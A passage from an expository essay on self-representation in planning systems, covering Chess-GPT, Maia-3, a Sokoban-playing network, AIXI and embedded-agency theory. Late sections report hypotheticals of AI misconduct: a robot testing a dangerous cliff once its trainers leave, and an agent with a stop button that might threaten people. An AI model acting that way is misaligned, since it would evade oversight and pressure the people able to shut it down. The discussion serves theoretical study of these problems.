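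Karvonen first looked for an estimate of skill by training a linear probe to predict White's Elo rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the ratings lay between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess was usually close. He then gave the probe the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on the untrained network. The second figure is well above chance, presumably because even random layers preserve some information about the moves, so only the difference between the two figures is evidence of something the network learned.

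Karvonen then altered the estimate with a skill vector, the average of the activations over 2,000 games by strong players minus the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The table gives the larger network's score over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Starting position | Unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
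| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The fall to 11.9% could have come from general damage to the network, although more than 98% of its moves were still legal. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much better evidence that the vector carries information about skill, because damage wouldn't explain it.

That rise also shows that the unaltered network was playing below its ability. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network predicts what weak players would do next, because the game so far looks like one between weak players. To check this, he ran the skill probe on 4,000 games that began with random moves, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill.

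### Maia: skill as an input

Chess-GPT has to infer skill from the moves, but other networks are given it directly. The Maia project builds chess networks that predict human moves, including mistakes. According to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the original Maia of 2020 was a set of separate networks, each trained on players in one rating range, and Maia-2 replaced the set with a single network. Maia4All adapted the approach to predict the moves of particular people from a small number of their games.

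Monroe and colleagues' own network, Maia-3, takes two ratings as input, one for each player. It converts a rating k into a list of 128 numbers by mixing two lists that it learned in training, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A rating of 1500 gives γ = 0.7, so the result is 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". The network attaches both players' lists to each of the 64 squares and predicts the next move. The largest version matched the move the person played in 57.1% of test positions. The previous best was 55.9%, by a network more than four times as large that also used search.

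The rating changes how the network computes as well as what it plays. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* measured this effect in a Maia-3 network with fixed weights. The study removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. It then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by the effect of removing its heads. Between the lowest rating and the highest, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and a little over half a layer deeper for forks by other pieces.

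The shift also appeared for blunders, by between 0.2 and 0.3 layers, even though the network gave them less probability as the rating rose. This suggests that the shift doesn't only reflect growing confidence in good moves. So one set of weights can produce play at many levels, using its layers somewhat differently at each, and the rating selects the level. The rating can't describe the weights, because they are the same at 700 and at 2500.

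It could still describe how the network is about to play. If an operator sets Maia-3 to 1100, the number 1100 is a fairly good forecast of its strength in that game. But it works as an instruction. If a thermostat is set to 21 degrees and the room is at 18, the setting isn't mistaken about the room. Similarly, if Maia-3 played at 1400 with the input at 1100, it would have failed to match its setting, and the setting wouldn't have been false. In training the same input did describe somebody, namely the person who made the move. (Leela's contempt setting can be false about Leela, because it may record an estimate of how strong Leela already is.)

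Maia-3 may also infer something about a player that the rating leaves out. Monroe and colleagues found that its predictions improved substantially when the input included the seven preceding positions, and they note that people's earlier moves can reveal their plans and weaknesses. An experiment could give the network a rating of 2500 and a history full of blunders, then check whether its predictions follow the rating or the history.

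### Whose skill Chess-GPT represents

Chess-GPT's estimate of a player's skill is a much better candidate for self-representation than "mine" and "yours". It affects which moves the network makes, and it could be wrong. If a grandmaster opened with 20 random moves, the estimate would be far too low. A state that had these properties and was about the network itself would pass the three questions.

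*Does any internal state vary with facts about the planner while the task stays fixed?* Chess-GPT's estimate of the player's skill depends on the record of play, so it can differ between two games that reach the same position by different moves. If two games have identical records, but Chess-GPT made White's moves in one and a person made them in the other, the network receives the same characters and every activation is the same. If an operator made the network play worse by choosing its moves more randomly, the estimate would not respond until some of the bad moves had entered the record.

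When Chess-GPT plays White, White's earlier moves are its own, so an estimate of White's skill is partly an estimate of how Chess-GPT has been playing. This is like Perry's shopper and the man in the mirror. The estimate concerns Chess-GPT because Chess-GPT happens to be White, and it would work the same way if someone else were White.

Changing Chess-GPT's estimate of the player's skill changes its moves, but not in the way that a fact about the planner should change a plan. A player who learns that she is weak has a reason to avoid a sacrifice that only works if she finds a difficult follow-up, but no reason to start leaving pieces where her opponent can take them. In the team game, S avoided the knight sacrifice because W would probably miss the rook move, and this improved their chances. But in games from the normal starting position, lowering Chess-GPT's skill estimate cut its score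 from 69.6% to 11.9%. This makes sense if the network is predicting a weak player's moves, which include mistakes.

The games with random openings are the best test we have of whether that state could be wrong about the planner. If the low estimate in those games were about the network's ability, it would be badly wrong, since the same weights scored 43.2% after Karvonen added the skill vector. It is right as an estimate of whoever made the first 20 moves, because a program that moves at random is about as weak as a player can be. Training also supports this reading, because the network improved its predictions by estimating the skill of the people in the game records, who did not include Chess-GPT.

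Chess-GPT therefore represents the skill of the players whose game it continues. It is less clear whether that means White, the player to move or both players together. The regression probe targeted White's rating, but online opponents usually have similar ratings, so a probe could do well by detecting the general level of play. Karvonen added the skill vector at every character of the record, including the opponent's moves, so this intervention didn't separate the players either. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could collect games in which one player is rated at least 500 points above the other and train a separate probe for each player. They could then alter the state that one probe identifies and check whether only that player's predicted moves get worse.

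No experiment on the existing Chess-GPT could reveal a distinct estimate of its own skill, because nothing in its input distinguishes its moves from anyone else's. A modified version could have one if it were trained on a mixture of people's games and its own, with a tag at the start of each record showing whether a person or the network played White. Suppose this network plays at about 1400. Researchers could show it the same 2100-quality opening twice, once with each tag. If its estimate of White's skill stayed near 2100 with the "person" tag but fell towards 1400 with the "network" tag, it would have learned something about how strong the player behind that tag is.

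This still wouldn't be enough, because the tag might work like the name of any other player rated 1400. The network would have to use the estimate as an estimate of its own strength. Engineers could train it further to win games instead of predicting them, then offer it a choice between a safe move and a sacrifice that requires an accurate follow-up. If raising the estimate by activation patching made it choose the sacrifice, and lowering it made it play safe, the estimate would be affecting the plan the way a fact about the planner should. They could then weaken the part of the network that finds follow-up moves without changing the estimate. If the network kept choosing sacrifices it could no longer follow up, the estimate would be wrong about the network itself.

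## A Sokoban agent: planning for a figure on the board

In Sokoban, unlike in chess or Othello, a figure on the board stands for the player. It walks around a warehouse pushing boxes onto marked targets. A plan for solving the puzzle depends on where the figure is standing, so a planner might seem to represent its own location. Researchers have found such plans inside networks that play Sokoban and have traced how the networks turn them into steps, so we can check whether the figure's square counts as the planner's location.

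### The game and the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used boards of eight by eight squares with four boxes and four targets. At each step the figure moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. If it steps onto a square with a box, it pushes the box one square further. If a wall or a second box is in the way, nothing moves. The figure can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the puzzle becomes unsolvable. Avoiding such mistakes takes planning, which is why Sokoban is a common test of it.

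The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that carries activations over from one step to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and it runs through all three layers three times (three "ticks") before choosing a move. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, without giving it an explicit model of the game, such as the rules of chess that AlphaZero's search uses. The trained network solved 97.3% of new levels.

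These papers use "agent" for both the network and the figure. For example, Bush and colleagues describe levels in which "the agent itself is not present", meaning the board has no figure. Below, the *figure* is the thing on the board, and the *network* is the system that chooses its steps.

The network solves more levels if the researchers make the figure stand still for the first few steps. That suggests the network uses the extra time to plan. But its good play and the benefit from waiting could have other causes, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network.

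### Arrows on the floor

The researchers trained probes to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the figure will next step onto it, and the direction in which the figure will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never", which means that the event won't happen before the episode ends. The right value depends on what the network goes on to do, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode was over.

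Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The team therefore used F1 scores, which combine how often a probe is right when it gives an answer with how many of the true cases it finds. The table averages their scores over the five values, and a perfect score is 1. The last column is for probes that saw only the input for the square.

| What the probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Input only |
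|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the figure's next approach | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Direction of the next box push | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

Each probe used the activations at only one square. When the team added the eight surrounding squares, the input-only score for the figure's approach doubled to 0.46, while the layer 3 score rose only from 0.85 to 0.90. The network therefore keeps most of its information about a square at that square.

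The agent doesn't seem to keep a list of coming actions, such as "left, left, up". Bush and colleagues trained further probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from all the activations in a layer. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes but did only a little better than probes trained on the input. The team concluded that the network doesn't encode future actions in this form, at least not linearly.

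The plan is like arrows painted on a warehouse floor. Each arrow gives the direction of travel at a square, but not the step at which anything will get there. The plain route-finder's "left, left, right" listed the vehicle's actions in order, but in the Sokoban network much of that order follows from where the figure is and which arrow it reaches next.

### How the arrows change

The arrows form over several ticks. Some chains of arrows grow forward from the boxes, others grow backward from the targets, and several can grow during the same tick. When a forward chain meets a backward one, the box has a complete route.

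The network also revises routes that won't work. In one level, the arrows first take a box down a corridor to the nearest target. But with the box in the corridor, the figure couldn't reach the side it would have to push from next, and it would be cut off from another box. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In other levels, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, and then one route switches to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the arrows shifted around it.

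Bush and colleagues built another set of levels to measure how far the search reaches. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box with its own target is at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target scores a point but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels with no extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the network needed to stand still for three steps to do the same. Without extra time, the arrows in the long levels led the figure straight into the near box. With more time, a chain of arrows grew back from the far end, and once it reached the mouth of the corridor, the network changed its plan and pushed the near box out of the way.

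### Editing the arrows

To test whether the network follows the arrows, the team edited them much as Nanda and colleagues had edited Othello-GPT's discs. They added a probe's vector, either for "never" or for a direction, to the activations on a square. In 200 levels, the figure could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and the network normally chose the short one. The team added the "never" vector along the short path and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long path. In another 200 levels, they did the same with two routes for a box. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

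| Layer edited | Figure takes the long path | Random vectors | Box takes the long route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the figure's path, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The experiment is still stronger evidence of planning than we have for Leela Chess Zero's look-ahead, because the edits redirected whole episodes. The decoded arrows changed too, so the network seems to have formed a different plan and carried it out. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in two DRC networks of other shapes and, in preliminary tests, in a more ordinary network.

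### Reading the plan without probes

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study by another team, found a plan that affects behaviour in a DRC network. It also found that the figure often paces about before starting on the puzzle, and that the plan changes faster while it does. By pacing, the network appears to gain the extra time that experimenters had been giving it.

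Several of the same researchers later worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel has one activation per square. Many individual channels stand for a direction, so the researchers didn't need probes to find the plans. When a "right" channel for boxes is active on a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. The team assigned 59 of the 96 channels to the paths of the boxes or the figure. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

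The network extends a path with learned weights that copy activity from a square to its neighbour. For a "right" channel, one set of weights copies activity one square to the right, where a box goes when the figure pushes it right. Another set copies activity the opposite way, so a path can grow back from a target. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same weights carry back along a path, erasing it. If two directions are active on one square, they suppress each other until only the stronger remains. So the weights contain parts of a model of the game, although nobody trained the network to have one. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network closely and found the same main mechanisms in four others, but they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

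*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) offers weaker confirmation. Du and Chung gave groups of AI research agents the question and the network from the study by Bush and colleagues, but not its results. On average the agents recovered 75.8% of the main findings, though they missed that the network searches from both ends. Chung worked on both studies, and the models behind the agents may have seen the original paper in training.

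### The figure, the controls and the network

Like the boxes, the figure is an object on the board that takes up a square and can't move through walls. Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mark where things are. Most mark the targets, and some also mark boxes or the figure. In these channels, the figure's location is just another fact about the board.

The figure is also the object that the network's outputs move, and Taufeeque and colleagues found where the network selects the action for the figure's square. Four channels, one for each direction, pick out the next action at that square. Four more spread that action across the board, and the last part of the network reads it from there. If the arrow on one square points right and the arrow on another points up, the network outputs "right" when the figure is on the first square and "up" when it is on the second. Moving a box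 also changes the plan, but only the figure's square determines which arrow becomes the output. By editing the four channels at the figure's square, the researchers could make the network take a different action in 98.9% of cases.

The network runs on a computer and has no position on the board, so no square of the warehouse is nearer to it than any other.

Much of the planning doesn't involve the figure. When Bush and colleagues removed it from the board, the network still drew routes connecting boxes to targets, even though its outputs could no longer affect anything. In some of these levels the routes later vanished, which the team couldn't explain. They also found fewer errors in the box routes than in the figure's, and they suspect the network plans for the boxes first and adds the figure's steps where it needs them. The published examples without a figure show only box routes, and it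 would be useful to know whether any arrows for the figure remain.

If the planner is the network, its record of the figure's square doesn't pass the three-question test. The record varies with the board, which is part of the task, and stays the same if engineers move the network to another computer. Changing the record would probably change the plan, but any error in it would be about the figure, not the network. The network is like the route-finder on a server in another city, and the figure is like the van.

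Someone could instead count the network and the figure as one system, with the figure as its body. The record would then resemble the label "R" on the map of Cappelen and Dever's robot, which counted as a self-representation because the software used R's position to steer the robot's own motors. This boundary is possible, but the figure is a poor body because the network could lose control of it without any change in its activations. Suppose a person took over the controls and happened to make the same steps the network would have made. The network's activations depend only on its weights and the boards it has seen, so they would all be the same. The record therefore represents the figure, but not as the figure that the network's outputs move.

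Training never required the network to make that distinction. Each level had one figure, the input marked its square, and the figure always responded to the network's outputs. The link between the figure and the outputs is built into the weights, just as the programmers built in the location of Robbie's fixed arms. If the person at the controls chose a different step, the network would at most receive a board with the figure somewhere unexpected. That would be a weak clue, because a program drew each action in training at random from the network's probabilities, and the figure often didn't take the most likely step.

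### Whether the arrows are about the network

The arrows for the figure are a better candidate for self-representation than its location. They predict what the figure will do, and since the network chooses the figure's steps, they in effect predict the network's choices. They are also more specific to the network than Leela's encoded moves, which researchers tested in positions where Leela's move was also the best move. When a box has two equally good routes, the level doesn't determine which one the network will take, but the arrows end up marking only one. In the long-corridor levels, the arrows even show the mistake the network is about to make.

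But the arrows help produce the choices they predict. When the researchers edited them, the network usually followed the edited arrows, so the edit gave the network a new plan rather than a false belief about itself. If the network drops a route halfway through, the old arrows are an abandoned plan. Bush and colleagues similarly regard most errors in the arrows as intermediate steps in planning, because later steps almost always correct them. An arrow would be a false prediction about the network only if some other part of the network used it as a forecast, and neither team reports this.

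A state that tracked the network's progress in planning would come closer to self-representation. In some levels, the researchers opened a shorter route by removing a wall, but the network kept to its old one. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives. Such a mark would change as planning progressed, even if the board stayed the same. It would affect whether the network kept planning, and it could be wrong, for instance if a route marked as complete still had a gap. It would therefore be a small self-representation, much like the estimate of search speed in Leela's engine.

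A simpler explanation, though, is that the arrows may just hold each other in place once they join a box to a target, with no separate state recording that the route is finished. Similarly, the figure may pace because no arrow has reached its square yet. Researchers could look for a state that differs between finished and unfinished routes, then copy it from a finished route into an unfinished one without changing the arrows. If the network then stopped planning and set off with a gap in its route, it would be using the state as a record of its own progress.

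### Finding out which figure one controls

In other games, the player can't tell at first which figure is theirs. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues built several "self-finding" tasks out of simple video games. To play well, a player has to work out which of the candidates on the screen they are. The 124 human players were nearly optimal, while well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which can learn far more complex video games, were far from optimal.

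The tasks come from a proposal that a minimal self would have two parts: a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, and the recognition of that body as the agent. De Freitas and colleagues describe the second part as a tag on the representation in an earlier version of the paper. The Sokoban network has the first part if we count the figure as its body. Its only version of the second part is the fixed link in its weights, which is enough as long as there is only one figure and the input marks it.

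A made-up example shows what self-finding adds. Four identical figures are on a board. One obeys the player, and each of the others moves in a random direction at every step. The player presses "left". The player's own figure moves left, and each of the others has a one in four chance of doing the same. After k steps, the average number of other figures that have matched every key press is

3 × (1/4)^k

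This is 0.75 after one step, 0.19 after two and 0.05 after three. A player can therefore usually find the right figure within a few steps by comparing key presses with movements. Studying the board alone is not enough, because the figures look the same.

Suppose a network solves this game by keeping a record of which figure it controls. The record would differ between two games with the same board if the network's outputs were connected to different figures. It would also change the plan in the right way, since the network has to plan from the square of the figure it can move. If an experimenter secretly connected the controls to another figure, the record would be wrong until the network detected the mismatch. The record passes on all three questions even if we count only the network as the planner, because what the network's outputs are connected to is a fact about the network. The record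 would still contain nothing about the computer, so in that respect the network would resemble an agent whose computer lies outside its model of the world.

The poor results of the 2023 algorithms suggest that a system can learn to play hard games without learning to find itself in this sense. They are weaker evidence about planning, because a high score in a video game doesn't prove that an algorithm plans, and a DRC network, which has a memory of earlier steps, might do better.

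More recent systems have faced a related test with mirrors. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), an AI agent based on a vision-language model has a simulated body whose colour it can't see directly. It has to find a mirror, recognise the reflection as its own, and use the colour to decide where to go. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with a task-success score of 0.905. Some other agents often consulted the mirror without identifying themselves correctly, and several kept stating a colour for themselves when there was no mirror. As with the leaking robot's fluent "I", what an agent says about itself is poor evidence that it has the relevant information. *MirrorBench* (2026) adapts psychologists' mirror test for children and animals, and reports that even the strongest models did substantially worse than people at every level.

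The mirror tests require an agent to learn something about its body that the task description leaves out, so passing one is better evidence of self-representation than solving a Sokoban level. But unlike in the 2023 games, an agent could pass by assuming that whatever appears in a mirror is itself, without comparing its actions with what moves.

A version of Sokoban with two figures would directly test a network already known to plan. The existing network would probably do badly, since the channels that pick out the next action would presumably do so at both figures' squares, and the two actions might conflict. Researchers could then train a new network on levels where it controls only one figure and the input doesn't mark which. If it learned to solve them, they could look for a state that tracks the controlled figure, then patch in the same state from a game where the network controls the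 other figure. The network might then start planning from the wrong figure's square, while the arrows for the boxes stayed much the same.

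## AIXI: an ideal planner with no place in its own world model

Researchers can overlook a state in a trained network that represents the planner. AIXI leaves less room for doubt because it is a definition, not a program, and a single equation specifies everything it does. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. If every planner must represent itself, AIXI must do so too.

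### The formula

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice at step k as

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

This is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and q is a program that simulates an environment. The program takes the actions a_1 to a_m as input and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum covers every program whose output matches a given series of observations and rewards. Part of that series has already happened, so the sum excludes programs that contradict the past. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight.

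The square bracket adds up the rewards from step k to the last counted step, m. Each Σ over o and r averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that step. The arg max at the front gives the action to take now.

Nobody can run this calculation. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) traces the problem to the measure of simplicity, because no program can work out the length of the shortest program for every possible environment. Even if those lengths were known, the paper adds, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible in practice.

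Suppose a small version of AIXI has two levers and two turns, and only two programs fit its past observations. Program A is 3 bits long and program B is 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1.

| | Program A (weight 0.8) | Program B (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever pays | 5 | 5 |
| Right lever pays | 4 | 8 |

For a single turn, left is better. It pays 5, while right pays 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 on average.

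With two turns, pulling left first reveals nothing, because both programs pay 5. Left is then still the better choice, and the total is 10. Pulling right first reveals which program is correct. If it pays 4, AIXI pulls left next and gets 9 in all. If it pays 8, AIXI pulls right again and gets 16. The average is

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 16 = 10.4

so AIXI pulls right. Its plan is "right, then left after a 4 or right after an 8".

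The second action appears in this calculation only as a variable. The max operator compares the two levers and selects the better one, and programs A and B take the lever as an input. Neither program predicts which lever AIXI will pull or contains anything that pulls levers, and a person could work out the same plan by hand from the same table.

### What the candidate programs leave out

In Hutter's diagram, the agent and the environment are two machines that read from and write to shared tapes. Each also has a private work tape, so the environment can change what AIXI observes but not how AIXI calculates. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

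A second obstacle is that every candidate environment is a computable program and AIXI isn't computable, so no candidate can contain AIXI. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits that run within a time t, but its own calculation takes time on the order of t × 2^l. With l = 20, that is about a million times the limit for each candidate.

AIXI could still learn a lot about its hardware. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) debates Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, who proposes a scanner that reports the states of the computer's transistors as observations. Bensinger replies that the agent could predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still calculate its future actions as if nothing could happen to the machine doing the calculating. It would model the hardware as one more object in the environment, like the figure on the Sokoban board.

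AIXI would also do well in the game where the player controls only one of four identical figures. Its observations would soon rule out programs in which its actions move the wrong figure. The remaining programs would encode which figure its outputs move, and in that game this counted as a fact about the planner. So AIXI can represent what its outputs are connected to, but not the process that computes them.

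In the lever game, AIXI doesn't need even the first kind of information. If the levers and payments stay the same, changing the machine changes nothing in the calculation, so the answer to the first of the three questions is no. Changing the weights does change the plan, but any error in the weights is an error about the levers rather than about the machine.

The number m is a possible exception. Hutter introduces it as the agent's lifetime, and it affects the plan, since AIXI would pull left if it had one turn and right if it had two. If somebody unplugged the machine early, m would overstate its lifetime. But m also determines which rewards count, so it is part of the task, and AIXI can't revise it.

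### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Anvil Problem*, predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". AIXI pulled the right lever partly to find out what reward it gave, and the same calculation can lead it to drop an anvil on itself if a large reward might follow.

Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI, and one of its actions would drop an anvil on its computer. The formula still maximises over the actions that would come after the anvil lands. Some candidate programs may return no reward afterwards, whatever the robot does, and if they have enough weight, the robot won't drop the anvil. But no program can represent the anvil as destroying the machine doing the maximising.

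A program can stop producing output, which comes close to representing death, and Wyeth and Hutter note that the probabilities allow for an interaction that ends. In the comments on his post, Bensinger replies that such a program is more like a prediction that everything ends, including AIXI, than a picture of a world that continues without AIXI.

Xia's most practical suggestion is to use rewards as a substitute for pain. A trainer would lower the reward whenever the robot lifted an anvil or approached a cliff. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger replies that the robot would learn what its trainers think is dangerous and could miss a danger they hadn't foreseen. Small punishments near the edge might not outweigh a possible large reward at the bottom. And if the robot noticed that punishments came only when a trainer was near the button, it might test the cliff once everyone had left.

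Commenters on Bensinger's post were less worried. Cyan remarked that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed Cyan's own children without parental supervision. itaibn0 imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places. After losing one machine, AIXI could no longer observe or act there, so it could learn the effects of such a loss. The simplest extrapolation is that losing the last machine would leave it unable to do anything, which is close enough to death for most purposes.

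Engineers could also interfere with the hardware without destroying it. In one variant of AIXI, the agent recalculates which action it would have chosen at each past step and compares it with the action its body took. If a magnet near a circuit causes a mismatch, the agent can learn that physical events affect which actions its body performs. It could then avoid an anvil as a permanent source of interference, even though none of its hypotheses represents its choices as depending on the computer.

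Yudkowsky's prediction need not hold for every AIXI-like robot, because training could make the harmful action look bad. But the agent would then be avoiding low rewards or blocked actions, not its own destruction. The assumption that AIXI is indestructible is built into the row of maximisations, much as the builders of Robbie's fixed arms relied on the arms staying put. AIXI has no state that falsely represents it as indestructible.

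### Agents inside their worlds

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic and contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game and can treat himself as an atom that never changes. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, which means she is inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same kinds of parts, so events in it can damage or improve her.

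Simply adding the agent to its own world model creates new problems. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and already knows it will take the five. The probability of taking the ten is then 0. To work out what would follow from taking it, the agent would have to calculate

P(outcome | ten) = P(outcome and ten) / P(ten) = 0/0

which is undefined. AIXI avoids this problem because its programs take actions as inputs and give them no probabilities.

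An agent that reasons by proof can even end up taking the five. Suppose it searches for proofs about how much it would get from each bill, takes the five if it can prove that the five gets it more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it proved the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0", it would take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

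A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this too. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five, so representing its own choice has made it worse at choosing.

### Predicting one's own actions

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead of maximising over them. It has a weighted mixture of environments, ξ, as AIXI does, and a second mixture, ζ, of policies that might describe its own behaviour. After each action, the policies that gave that action a high probability gain weight. Given the history h, the agent chooses

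π_S(h) = arg max_a Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the expected total reward, according to ξ, of taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. There is one maximisation, for the present step.

Suppose Self-AIXI plays the lever game, and ζ predicts that it will pull left on the second turn with probability 0.9, whatever it sees on the first. Starting with left is then worth

5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 9.98

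Pulling the right lever first is worth 8.9 if program A is correct and 13.3 if program B is, or 9.78 on average. Self-AIXI therefore pulls left, although AIXI would pull right. Finding out about the right lever is worth less to an agent that probably won't use the information. The chess program S had the same problem with its partner W, but here the agent can't rely on its own next action.

The prediction is also wrong. If Self-AIXI pulled right and received 8, it would then compare the two levers and certainly pull right again, but the mixture ζ gave that a probability of only 0.1.

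Catt and colleagues argued that such errors shrink as ζ learns from the agent's actions, and that Self-AIXI's performance eventually matches AIXI's. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. But *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that their proof relies on unjustified assumptions and repairs it by having the agent sometimes act at random. In the lever game, for example, an agent that pulls left because it predicts it will pull left keeps confirming its prediction, but a random pull of the right lever could reveal a payment of 8.

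Random actions also help answer the question about variation. If engineers raised the rate of random actions from one in a hundred to one in ten, the levers would stay the same, but ζ would come to predict different behaviour. The answer to all three questions is therefore yes, because the prediction varies with a fact about the planner, changes the plan and can be wrong about the planner.

A predicted policy is a self-representation in Self-AIXI because the agent uses it to work out what its own options are worth, given what it will do later. This is true even though ζ extrapolates from whoever produced the recorded actions, and would predict a person's habits if a person had pulled the levers so far. Chess-GPT similarly estimates the skill of whoever made the moves, but it uses its estimate to continue a game in the same style. Self-AIXI's self-representation is narrow, since it covers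 how the agent tends to act and leaves out what it is made of and where it is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

Self-AIXI still isn't an embedded agent. As Wyeth and Hutter point out, it treats its policy and its environment as independent. If it watched an anvil crush an identical robot, it could update its weights on environments but not its weights on policies, which change only in response to its own actions.

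*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removed this separation. Its agents consider whole universes that generate both their observations and their actions. What happens to similar agents can then be evidence about the agent itself, and vice versa. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. Either would gain by defecting alone, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence of its twin's choice and cooperate. Seeing the crushed robot could presumably lower such an agent's expectation that it would still act after an anvil hit it.

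The agent's predictions are guaranteed to be good only if one of the universes it considers is the true one, with the agent in it. Meulemans and colleagues arrange this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. A cruder approach is to apply AIXI's preference for short programs directly to the combined series of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even when the environment only repeats each action back to the agent. In their proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a series itself.

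### A model of the policy that the plan never uses

A system can also learn to predict itself without using that knowledge to plan. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses two diagrams to describe an agent. The *learning world* shows the agent acting and recording what happens. The *planning world* is a model the agent builds from this record to find the best actions.

Each entry in the record contains a state, an action and the next state. A learning system can use these entries to build a function L that predicts how the environment responds. The same entries show how the agent behaves, so a second learning system could build a function M that predicts the agent's policy. Holtman calls M a type of "compute core self-knowledge", but none of his agents use it to construct a planning world. The agents' future actions are open choices in their planning worlds, as they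 are in AIXI's formula.

M would vary with the agent's policy and could be wrong about it. But changing M wouldn't change the plan, so the answer to the second question is no. If another part of the system used M, say to report the system's habits to an operator, M could be a self-representation there without playing any part in planning. Proposals for systems ignorant of themselves would have to prevent M from forming, whereas this design only has to keep M out of the planning world.

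Holtman also leaves out some facts about the agent on purpose. One of his agents has a stop button that works in the learning world but has no effect on the agent in the planning world. The agent may predict that somebody will press the button, but it plans as if it could keep acting afterwards, so it has no direct reason to stop them. Holtman warns that it may still have an indirect reason, for example if it could achieve its goal by threatening people and they would be more likely to give in without a working button.

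### What an ideal case can prove

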